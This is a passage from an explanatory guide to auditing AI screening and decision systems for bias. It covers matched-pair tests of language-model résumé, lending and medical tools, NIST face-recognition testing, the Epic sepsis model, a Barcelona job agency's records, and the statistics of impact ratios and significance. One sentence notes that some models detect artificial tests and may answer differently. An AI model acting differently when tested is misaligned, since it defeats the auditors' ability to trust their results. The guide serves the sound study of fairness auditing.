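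An auditor should therefore test the supermarket's screener as the supermarket will run it, with the same instructions, job advertisement and type of output. If a vendor tested the underlying model with a different prompt and found no problems, that is weak evidence about the finished product.

### Lending and medicine

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took real American mortgage applications, varied the credit score and stated the applicant's race. Their main model, GPT-4 Turbo, recommended approving Black applicants less often than otherwise identical White ones, by 8.5 percentage points at an average credit score and 13.3 points at a low one. A Black applicant needed a credit score about 52 points higher than a White applicant for the same chance of approval. The researchers found similar patterns in eight models, and also found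 disparities when they signalled race through a name or a city.

Lenders should not give an underwriting program an applicant's race, but most will give it the location of the house. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a test very close to Etzioni and Li's 2019 suggestion of changing a loan applicant's address. They started with real applications that a lender had refused, all from neighbourhoods with many Black, Hispanic or Asian residents. For each one they found a mostly White neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level, and changed only the neighbourhood's details. This produced 8,373 pairs.

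Three of the four models, all small open ones, refused the version from the minority neighbourhood significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the same applications from White ones. The fourth model, from Mistral, showed almost no gap in its decisions. But when it refused both versions, it tended to list more reasons against the one from the minority neighbourhood. An applicant who receives a longer list has more to fix before reapplying, and an audit that counted only approvals would have missed this difference.

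These gaps probably overstate the risk in practice, because the prompt gave the neighbourhood's minority share as a percentage, which a careful lender would leave out. A fairer test of a working system would supply the address and other details exactly as the lender's software does.

Developers and deployers often try to fix such gaps by telling the model to be fair. In Bowen and colleagues' experiment, an instruction to "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 percentage points. Agarwal and colleagues tried three fairness instructions, but none reduced the disparities consistently, and in some conditions the instructions made the disparities worse. Karvonen and Marks found that such instructions stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. These mixed results are a good reason to require rerunning the test after any fix,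 as the supermarket's regulator did.

In medicine, researchers alter a clinical vignette, a short written description of a patient. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues, who wrote 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, keeping the clinical facts the same, and collected more than 1.7 million answers from nine models. The models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as for other patients. They also recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

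Models also differ in whom they disadvantage. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a 2025 evaluation of three Chinese models, found that Qwen more often recommended transferring uninsured patients and judged women to need less pain medication. Another, Baichuan, was more likely to leave ethnic minorities out of the teaching cases it wrote.

Vohra and Ravikiran's models, by contrast, showed no clear bias in sorting emergency patients. The models were newer, but the study also indicated patients' backgrounds only through names, while Omar and colleagues stated them outright. In medicine, a changed answer is only a reason to look further, because a doctor may have good reason to treat two patients differently. For example, a man and a woman with the same chest pain may need different checks. The differences Omar and colleagues found count as bias because neither clinical reasoning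 nor established guidelines supported them.

### Changes that should not matter to anyone

Matched pairs work equally well for testing features unrelated to race or gender. For example, an auditor can submit the same résumé in two file formats. If the screener gives different answers, it is unreliable for every applicant.

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, which their makers claimed could work out a job applicant's personality from a résumé or LinkedIn profile. The researchers began with assumptions that had to hold for the products to be useful, such as that a person's personality doesn't depend on a file format. They collected documents from 94 graduate students at New York University, made altered copies and compared the scores. They needed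 no cooperation from either company, only subscriptions costing about $3,000.

They measured stability by correlation, where 1 means two sets of scores rank people identically and 0 means the sets are unrelated. They treated 0.90 as the bare minimum for tests that affect individuals.

| Change to the input | Product | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
|---|---|---|
| PDF or Word file | Humantic AI | 0.98 to 1.00 |
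| PDF or plain text | Crystal | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Résumé with or without a link to the applicant's LinkedIn page | Humantic AI | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | Crystal | 0.23 to 0.53 |

Two people's "steadiness" scores on Crystal roughly doubled when they submitted a PDF instead of plain text, and two other people's roughly halved. When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI apparently took its information from LinkedIn and ignored the résumé.

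Time is a possible confounder, since the researchers scored some of the paired documents about four months apart and a vendor might have updated its product in between. But it probably explains little, because when they resubmitted the same résumés a month later, Crystal's scores were identical and Humantic AI's barely changed.

This kind of test avoids the hardest arguments about fairness, because few people would defend marking down an applicant for using plain text. But passing it proves little, because a useless program that gave every applicant the same score would also pass.

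### Using a language model to write the cases

Auditors can have a language model write new test cases, because writing hundreds of convincing résumés by hand is slow and public collections may already be in the training data of the model being tested. Tamkin and colleagues did this at Anthropic in 2023, producing 116 decision scenarios on subjects such as hiring and credit. Karvonen and Marks later reused these scenarios.

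Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, generated pairs of résumés with a known right answer. They collected 186 job advertisements and had a language model list the required and preferred qualifications in each, then write a base résumé with exactly the required ones. The model removed one, two or three required qualifications to make a worse candidate, or added the same number of preferred qualifications to make a better one. Any sensible screener should choose a candidate who has every relevant qualification the other has and at least one more, and should call a tie when their relevant qualifications are the same.

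The researchers could therefore test competence as well as bias. When two candidates differed by one qualification, GPT-5 picked the better one in 83% to 90% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 87% to 93%. When the candidates differed by three, both models were right at least 98% of the time. Most models erred mainly by calling a tie. The models did worse with equally qualified candidates, and several often picked one when they should have declined to choose. When awards or memberships made race and gender explicit, the models wrongly preferred White men less often than candidates from other groups.

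An auditor who generates cases this way must check that they are correct, realistic and varied enough. Castleman and colleagues read 80 pairs themselves and removed four with minor errors, such as a skill that had changed only in the summary at the top. Those four were 5% of the sample, which is close to the error rates of the better models, so faulty cases could account for some of the apparent mistakes. They also dropped pairs with only trivial edits. These corrections changed the scores by 0.4 percentage points on average and by 3 points at most.

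The researchers used two models to write the résumés in case one had a peculiar style. When the résumés in a pair differed by two qualifications, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 90% of the pairs that Gemini wrote but only 74% of those that Claude wrote. To check realism, the researchers repeated the test on anonymised résumés that people had posted on Reddit. The models' accuracy fell by 9 percentage points on average, although their ranking stayed broadly the same. Invented résumés are apparently easier to judge than real ones, so an auditor should assume the scores overstate how accurately the models judge real résumés.

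Coverage is harder to check, because no one can list every kind of applicant. At a minimum, the base cases should cover the jobs in question and include plenty of borderline applicants, since Bowen and colleagues found the widest gaps among riskier loans. They should also cover the groups that might be harmed. Most of these audits compare Black with White applicants and men with women, but Keita and colleagues note that in field experiments on human employers, discrimination against disabled and older applicants is at least as severe as discrimination by ethnicity.

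Some groups are also hard to signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models which group each version was meant to signal. The models recognised the Black, Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions almost every time, the Native American ones 48% of the time and the White ones 8% of the time, mostly because they said they couldn't tell.

### Objections to changing one feature

Critics of name-based tests point out that a name conveys more than race. Americans may associate the name Lakisha with a poorer family as well as a Black one, so a screener that rejects an applicant with that name might be reacting to class. Vohra and Ravikiran concede that they could not separate race from class. An auditor can reduce the problem by using many names, including ones common among well-off Black families, and by trying other signals of race.

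Karvonen and Marks varied the candidates' colleges, replacing Georgetown and Emory with Howard and Morehouse, historically Black institutions of broadly comparable standing. Open models still favoured the candidates with links to the Black colleges. The researchers then found the pattern inside each model that distinguished Black from White applicants in unrelated test cases, and neutralised it. The gap between the two groups of candidates shrank, which suggests that the models had been responding at least partly to race. This check requires access to a model's internals.

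For many purposes the auditor doesn't need to determine whether race or class explains a result. If a screener penalises names that mostly Black people have, most of the people it harms are Black, whatever association it has learned. The auditor should then report a penalty on those names without attributing it to either race or class.

Altered cases can also be implausible. If a wealthy suburb has almost no Black residents, the system's response to an application that combines a typically Black name with an address there may reflect the unusual combination rather than how the system treats real people. Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by deleting contradictory details, which makes the applications blander than real ones. Agarwal and colleagues chose neighbourhoods with similar incomes in the same area, but this excludes every application that has no similar White neighbourhood nearby,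 and those may come from the most segregated places. Some models also detect that a test is artificial, which might change how they answer.

Even a good pair of cases tests only one step of a longer process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 experiments on racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of them followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those 13 found substantial further discrimination after the callback. A screener may treat Emily and Lakisha identically, but the manager who considers them next may still discriminate.

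The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann makes a more fundamental objection in a 2019 article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*. In the comedy sketch behind the title, Murphy disguises himself as a White man and discovers how much better people treat him. Matched pairs rely on a similar idea, that one can switch a person's race and hold everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that researchers can switch the signs of race, such as skin colour or a name. But if race is a social category, it also consists of how institutions treat people and what others expect of them. The schools, neighbourhoods and jobs open to someone are then part of what it means to be Black in America, so a test cannot simply hold them fixed while switching race. An experiment cannot determine what to hold fixed, because that requires a moral judgement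 about which differences an employer may fairly act on.

For example, suppose that the screener marks everyone down for gaps like the seven-month one on the checkout applicant's résumé, and that Black applicants have longer gaps because other employers take longer to hire them. Emily and Lakisha have the same gap, so the screener gives them the same answer and the audit finds no discrimination. By holding the gap fixed, the auditor treats it as a fair reason to reject someone.

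I find this objection much stronger against a clean result than against a bad one.

If the screener accepts Emily and rejects Lakisha on the same record, the supermarket needs to explain the difference under any theory of race. Finding no difference is less informative, and Gaebler and colleagues reach a similar view on more practical grounds. A screener that deleted names before reading applications would pass every name test. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues removed names, pronouns and other obvious clues from their applications, a simple statistical model could still predict race and gender quite accurately from the remaining text. An auditor who finds no difference between matched pairs should therefore also compare selection rates among real applicants. Those rates would reflect the effect of the seven-month gap, but they would not show whether the supermarket was right to count it.

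## Testing with real cases

The supermarket's auditor can learn things from real applications that 500 invented résumés cannot show, such as how many people with long career gaps apply and how many of them the screener rejects. Auditors use real records in three ways.

Auditors can analyse past decisions. For example, an auditor could take a supermarket's log of last year's job applications and count how many men and women its AI screener marked "interview". The count shows how the screener treated real applicants, but only for the version the supermarket was using then.

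They can also replay old records through the system, either unchanged or with one detail altered, as Agarwal and colleagues did with neighbourhoods. Replay works even on a program that nobody has used yet. Each record must look as it did on the day of the original decision. If a loan file has since gained a note about a missed payment, the model's input includes the answer it is supposed to predict.

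Finally, an auditor can collect records with known correct answers, keep them secret, and test every new product on them. This secrecy prevents developers from training on the answers, and using the same records lets the auditor compare products from different vendors.

### Face recognition and NIST's secret photographs

Face recognition can be tested well with a secret dataset because whether two photographs show the same person is a matter of fact. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) test that Etzioni and Li cited used public photographs instead. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's software to compare all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, 11 of them people of colour. People of colour held about a fifth of the seats, so the software misidentified roughly 10% of members of colour and 4% of the other members. Amazon objected that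 the ACLU had left the software on its default confidence setting, which was lower than the company recommended for police work.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs much larger tests with photographs that developers don't see. For a 2019 study, it tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, from the records of the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI. It counted false positives, where the software matches photographs of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

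In one-to-one comparisons, like those at a passport gate, false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for White ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no gap between Asian and White faces. When the software searched a database of 1.6 million mugshots for a match, African American women had the highest rates of false positives. In a police search, a false positive can put an innocent person on a list of suspects. Not every algorithm had this problem, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

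NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the two errors tend to have different causes. False negatives often come from poor photographs, such as underexposed pictures of people with dark skin. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, possibly because developers trained the algorithm on too few faces from the affected group.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a June presentation by the 2019 study's lead author, reports that false match rates still vary by demographic group for most algorithms that developers submit. At the same threshold, one algorithm from 2023 wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, but about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65.

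NIST has interrupted its testing twice since mid-2025. Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* reported a pause until 8 September 2025 for new computers and datasets. The government shutdown that October stopped the tests again, according to the same outlet's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate*. The tests have since resumed, and SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results* (2026) reported new search results in August 2026.

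An unpublished test dataset is not fully secret if it includes people whose data is already public. NIST announced in *New ELFT Dataset* that it had added more than 2,000 unpublished prints to a fingerprint test. The prints came from the same collection exercise as a public research database, so NIST used only people who do not appear in that database. Otherwise, a developer could have trained its software on other prints from the same fingers.

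NIST does not test finished commercial products, and a good NIST score is not a certificate. The number of false alarms also depends on who is in the customer's database. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks 10,000 visitors a day against 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of one in a million, it should expect 10,000 × 500 ÷ 1,000,000 = 5 false alarms a day.

Unequal error rates can give one group far more false matches than another. In another of Grother's examples, a database holds 20,000 people from a group with a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from a group with a rate of 1 in 10 million. If the operator searches for 1,000 people from each group, none of whom is in the database, the first group gets about 200 false matches and the second about 8. An auditor therefore needs the deployer's own records as well as NIST's results.

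### The Epic sepsis model

Vendors also test on real records, but their results may not hold elsewhere. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, used 405,000 patient encounters to develop and validate a model that warns staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the model on the records of adults admitted to the University of Michigan's hospitals in 2018 and 2019.

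Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that the model had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63, which the researchers called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

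The study covered more than 38,000 hospitalisations, and Patient Safety Solutions gives the model's sensitivity as 33% and its specificity as 83%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, or 70 in every 1,000. The model would flag about 23 of those 70 and miss 47. It would also raise about 158 false alarms among the other 930, so only about one alarm in eight would be correct.

Part of the dispute was over what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The health news site STAT reported that in 2022 Epic overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

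### Half a million entries from a job agency

An audit of past decisions can also cover the people who work with the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. When an employer sends in a vacancy, an analyst turns it into search terms, searches a commercial platform called TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell divided this process into seven stages and analysed about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy from September 2017 to September 2022.

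Overall, men and women seemed to do equally well. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that could be chance. But the shortlisting rates differed for some kinds of job and candidate:

| Vacancy or candidate | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% |
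| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% |

The agency shortlisted non-binary candidates in only 3.5% of pairings, but that is about ten shortlistings in just 285 pairings. The data contained nobody aged 55 or over, although that group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. They may have been excluded from the service, or only from the dataset.

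The audit could not establish the causes. It had no data on candidates' skills or experience, and TalentClue's vendor did not disclose how the platform matches people to jobs. Analysts could filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The significance tests may also overstate the evidence, because one person can appear in many pairings.

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York City requires would have found the system fair. That is plausible for salary and age, which New York's calculation leaves out. It is less convincing for gender overall, because New York counts who moves forward in the hiring process, which here would mean the shortlist. In 2017 the agency shortlisted about 18% of candidates, and the gap between men and women was 6.5 percentage points. A New York audit that year would have shown that gap. By 2022 it had shrunk to 1.3 points,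 although the overall rate had also fallen, to about 9%.

The figures for hiring are less reliable than those for shortlisting, because the agency did not systematically collect employers' final decisions. If employers rejected the women on their shortlists, the agency might never have found out.

### When nobody knows what would have happened

Lenders have a similar gap in their records. Suppose a lender approves 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 540 of the 600 repay. The auditor cannot know how many of the other 400 would have repaid, because nobody lent them the money. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem.

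Now suppose the auditor replays all 1,000 applications through a new model. It also approves 600 people, but the lender refused 100 of them, so no one knows whether those 100 would have repaid. Of the 500 whom both the lender and the model approved, 465 repaid. The new model's repayment rate could therefore be anywhere from 77.5%, if none of the 100 would have repaid, to 94.2%, if all of them would have. An auditor who ignored the 100 would report a rate of 93% and conclude, without enough evidence, that the new model does better than the lender, whose rate was 90%.

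The same gap can hide discrimination. If a lender wrongly refuses reliable borrowers from one neighbourhood, its records contain no repayments from them to prove the mistake.

At a minimum, auditors should report the whole range, as above. They can sometimes narrow it with other evidence. Some refused applicants will have borrowed elsewhere, and a credit bureau may have records of whether they repaid, though people who found another lender may be better risks than those who did not. If the lender assigns applications to loan officers roughly at random, auditors can also look at the most lenient officer's approvals, which include people stricter colleagues would have refused. Neither source covers applicants whom everyone refuses.

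The most informative remedy is for the lender to approve some refused applicants at random. If it lends to 40 of the 400 and 28 repay, the auditor can estimate that about 70% of the 400 would have repaid, give or take 14 percentage points. But the other 12 default, and the lender loses money on their loans. That may be acceptable for small loans, but it would be much harder to justify randomly releasing defendants whom a court would otherwise hold before trial.

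Lenders often use the cheaper method of assuming that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved ones with similar recorded finances. This is the weakest method, because a loan officer may have refused someone for a reason that isn't in the record.

The problem is milder in a hospital, which usually finds out whether a patient has sepsis regardless of what the model predicted. But treatment can still distort the result, because a useful warning will look like a false alarm if a doctor acts on it and prevents sepsis.

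### New York City's rule on data

New York City's hiring audits avoid the problem by comparing only how often a tool selects each group, not whether it selects the right people. The rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection makes historical data the default and specifies when an employer may use other data.

| Employer's situation | Data the audit may use |
|---|---|
| Has never used the tool | Other employers' historical data, or test data |
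| Has used it, but has too few records for a statistically significant audit | Historical data pooled with other employers', if it contributes its own, or test data |
| Has enough records | Its own historical data, or pooled data to which it contributes its own, but not test data |

An employer that relies on test data must explain publicly why it did not use historical data and how it obtained the test data. The rule does not define "statistically significant", so auditors have some discretion in deciding when there are too few records.

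Once the supermarket has enough records, it can no longer use matched pairs to satisfy the rule, though it could still commission them as an extra.

Pooling gives auditors enough records to study small groups and tools that each employer rarely uses, but it can hide a problem at one employer. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. The tool selects 50 men and 50 women at nine of them, but 50 men and 25 women at the supermarket, which has set it up differently. The pooled selection rates are 50% for men and 47.5% for women, an impact ratio of 0.95. The supermarket may publish that figure, even though its own ratio is 0.5.

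Pooling can also create a gap that no employer has. Suppose that one employer has 90 male and 10 female applicants and selects 80% of each sex, while another has 10 male and 90 female applicants and selects 20% of each. Together they select 74% of the men and 26% of the women. Auditors could avoid both errors by reporting each employer's results next to the pooled ones, though the rule does not require this.

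### Privacy and missing demographic data

Job applicants and patients rarely expect an auditor to read their files. When Gaebler and colleagues obtained real applications from the Texas school district, they removed addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and other people's names from the résumés by hand. Removing these details protects privacy but makes replay less faithful, since a screener that uses addresses may produce different results without them.

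Another solution is to leave the records where they are. Developers send their algorithms to NIST, so the photographs never have to leave the government. A company can also test its own system on its own records and have the auditor check the work. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, call this indirect verification and prefer it, partly because auditors who run tests may struggle to judge them impartially. They acknowledge that direct testing may be a better safeguard against rubber-stamping. If the company runs the test, the auditor should at least choose which records it uses, because the company could otherwise leave out those likely to expose failures.

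Removing personal details also makes bias harder to measure, because the auditor needs to know which group each person belongs to, and often nobody has recorded it. In the Barcelona data, 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked a country of origin. Gaebler and colleagues had no self-reported race or gender either, so they judged both from the interview videos. Such judgements may be wrong, and making them is feasible for 801 applicants but not for half a million entries.

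New York City requires employers to publish how many people the audit left out because their sex or race was unknown, but not how many of those people the tool selected. In the city's example, the tool selects 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women, an impact ratio of 0.98, and the audit leaves out 250 people. If all 250 were women whom the tool rejected, the ratio would fall to 0.81. That is an extreme case, but readers of the published summary could not rule it out.

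### Choosing between real and synthetic cases

Gaebler and colleagues used both real and altered applications for the same job. They first ran the real applications through GPT-3.5 and compared groups. When only the top score counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants. When the second-highest score also counted, White applicants passed more often. From these results, they could not tell whether the model was biased or the groups differed in their qualifications. They needed the altered applications to show that names and other signs of race and gender affected the scores.

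| Method | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing past decisions | Gaps among the people who really applied, including gaps that staff cause | The cause of a gap, and how a new version will behave |
| Replaying old records | How a new version would have treated earlier applicants, and its errors where outcomes are known | Outcomes for people who were refused, and changes in who applies |
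| Using a secret dataset | Error rates that are comparable between vendors | Problems in how a particular customer uses the product |
| Submitting synthetic matched pairs | Whether one feature changes the answer | Unfair effects of features that differ between real groups, such as career gaps |

Synthetic cases may be the only option for a new system with no records. Auditors can answer most of the important questions about face recognition with real photographs of known people. Audits of hiring and lending systems usually need both real and synthetic cases, because the right answer is disputed and real groups differ in many ways at once.

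The supermarket's auditor could test matched pairs before launch and analyse real decisions after a few months. Suppose the pairs show no effect of names, but the screener selects 48% of real White applicants and 36% of real Black ones. The auditor could then rerun the screener on these applicants' résumés with the career gaps filled in. If the difference shrank from 12 percentage points to 4, the screener's treatment of career gaps would account for about 8 of the 12 points, and the supermarket would have to explain why a gap matters for working on a checkout.

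## Turning the system's answers into a finding

Once the auditor has the system's answers, someone has to decide whether they show a problem. This requires a measure, such as the difference between two groups' selection rates, and a threshold at which the result counts as a failure. The auditor also has to allow for chance, because even a fair screener will rarely select exactly the same share of two groups of real applicants.

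### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

The standard calculation has two steps:

selection rate = people selected from a group ÷ people in the group

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In the supermarket's audit, the impact ratio for women was 0.75. For tools that give a score instead of a yes or no, New York City's rule replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

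The best-known threshold is four-fifths, or 0.8. It comes from guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces American employment discrimination law, issued jointly with other federal agencies. The EEOC (1978) generally treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact", but not a higher one. A ratio above 0.8 can still count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers, or if a recruitment drive has made the pool of applicants unusual.

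The agencies meant the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb for deciding which employers to look at. Many software developers mistakenly treat it as the legal definition of discrimination, as Raghavan and Kim (2024) explain in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. In court, someone challenging a neutral-looking practice for disparate impact must first show that it disproportionately screens out a protected group. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and necessary, and the claimant can reply that a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The impact ratio matters mainly at the first step, where courts still usually prefer significance tests. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient to establish discrimination. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a very small disparity can support a claim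 at all, according to Tobia's *Disparate Statistics*.

The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel has since concluded, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), that the guidelines are unconstitutional. It reasoned that they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of intent, which pushes employers to take race into account. The office would still accept statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination. Its opinion does not amend Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, or end private and state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out.

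The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reported that the government's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The withdrawal should not end New York City's audits, because the city wrote the formula into its own rule and never adopted 0.8 as a pass mark.

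The ratio has another weakness too, because it depends on how selective the employer is. Raghavan and Kim imagine one employer that hires 2% of White applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants, and another that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, although its hiring rates differ by only half a percentage point. The second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although its rates differ by 17 points. The second employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of White applicants, so Black applicants are 2.7 times as likely as White applicants to be rejected.

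When a tool gives scores, the ratio also depends on the pass mark. In Gaebler and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, lowering the pass mark reversed the racial gap, and at the lowest pass mark the gap almost vanished. An employer could pick a pass mark that equalises the selection rates even though the ranking still favours one group and influences later decisions. The auditor should therefore calculate the ratio at the pass mark the employer uses and at a few nearby ones.

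### Telling a real gap from chance

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 matched pairs to a screener, under the names A and B.

| Screener's decision on the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Accepts both | 300 |
| Accepts only A | 50 |
| Accepts only B | 30 |
| Rejects both | 620 |

The selection rates are 35% for A (350 of 1,000) and 33% for B (330 of 1,000). The impact ratio is 33 ÷ 35, or about 0.94, well above the 0.8 needed to pass the four-fifths rule.

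The gap is probably real all the same. In 920 pairs the screener gave both versions the same answer, so those pairs cannot show which name it prefers. If it had no preference, the other 80 should split roughly evenly, like 80 tosses of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far they are from an even split:

(only A − only B)² ÷ (only A + only B) = (50 − 30)² ÷ 80 = 5.0

A screener with no preference would produce a value of 5.0 or more about 2.5% of the time. This probability is the p-value. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%, so this one qualifies.

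If the auditor had instead used 1,000 unrelated résumés for each group and found the same rates, 35% and 33%, the p-value would be about 0.35, and chance could easily explain the gap. Unrelated applicants differ in experience and schooling, and those differences can easily obscure a gap of two percentage points. Matched pairs remove those differences. With unrelated résumés, the auditor would need about 8,800 per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point gap.

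The four-fifths rule can also fail a tool on weak evidence. If a tool selects 14 of 40 men and 10 of 40 women, the rates are 35% and 25% and the ratio is 0.71. But the p-value is about 0.33, and picking two more women and two fewer men would have made the rates equal. A tool that gave every applicant a 30% chance would fail the rule about half the time with groups of 40. With 1,000 people in each group, the same tool would fail roughly once in a thousand audits.

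Researchers noticed this problem early. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* showed that the rule can flag fair employers and miss unfair ones at high rates. In the simulations in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, the rule produced many false alarms, and adding a significance test removed a lot of them.

The next table gives each example a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true gaps that fit the data. The last row is the original audit of the supermarket's screener, in which 70 pairs favoured the man and 10 favoured the woman.

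| Test | Selection rates | Impact ratio | p-value | 95% interval for the gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 matched pairs | 35% and 33% | 0.94 | 0.025 | 0.25 to 3.75 |
| 1,000 unrelated cases per group | 35% and 33% | 0.94 | 0.35 | −2 to 6 |
| 40 unrelated cases per group | 35% and 25% | 0.71 | 0.33 | −10 to 30 |
| Supermarket's 500 matched pairs | 48% and 36% | 0.75 | Less than one in a billion | 9 to 15 |

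A significance test alone isn't enough either. With a million applicants in each group, the difference between selection rates of 30.0% and 30.2% would be statistically significant, though hardly anyone would call it discrimination. Raghavan and Kim note that courts consider both the size of a gap and its significance, and recommend the same for algorithms. An auditor can report both by publishing the interval next to the ratio.

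Small groups pose the opposite problem, since a test may have almost no chance of finding a gap that is really there. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, proposes using different statistical methods for large and small groups and working out the smallest disparity that each test could detect. For two equal groups of unrelated cases, a rough formula is:

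smallest detectable gap ≈ 2.8 × √(2r(1 − r) ÷ n)

Here r is the typical selection rate and n is the number of people in each group. The 2.8 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size at the usual 5% significance threshold. At a selection rate of 30%, the smallest detectable gap is about 29 percentage points with 40 people per group, 6 points with 1,000 and 2 points with 10,000. An audit that reports "no significant difference" for a group of 40 Native American applicants could therefore have missed a large gap.

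### When the same question gets different answers

A language model may accept a résumé once and reject it the next time. Suppose identical copies get different answers 6% of the time. In 1,000 matched pairs, about 60 would then get different answers even if the screener ignored names, roughly 30 in each direction. Noise could explain most of the 80 disagreements in the example above. McNemar's test still works, because noise is as likely to help A as B. But the auditor can't conclude that the name made the difference for any particular one of the 50 résumés on which only A succeeded. To test that, the auditor would have to submit both versions of the résumé repeatedly. If A succeeded 18 times out of 20 and B only 7, the name would be the likely cause.

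Repeating a case is useful for judging that case, but is a poor substitute for adding new ones. The uncertainty in the average gap has two parts:

variance = (variation between résumés ÷ number of résumés) + (noise ÷ number of queries per name)

Suppose the variation between résumés is 0.04 and the noise is 0.16. If the auditor submits 1,000 résumés once under each name, the standard error (the typical size of the error in the estimated gap) is √(0.04 ÷ 1,000 + 0.16 ÷ 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points. If the auditor submits 100 résumés ten times each, the standard error rises to 2.4 points, even though the number of queries is the same. Treating those repeats as 1,000 separate résumés would make the auditor too confident in the estimate. Gaebler and colleagues avoided this error by treating all altered versions of an application as one cluster when they calculated their confidence intervals.

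A prompt's wording can affect the results as much as random noise. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their prompt several times, and in one version told GPT-3.5 to follow federal anti-discrimination guidelines. The general pattern stayed the same. If it had changed, the auditor would have needed to report a range of results or test only the exact prompt the employer uses.

### Many comparisons, and stopping early

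An audit usually compares several groups, jobs and pass marks. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons of a perfectly fair system, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, each needs a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The 1,000-pair result, with its p-value of 0.025, would not count as significant even if it were one of only three comparisons.

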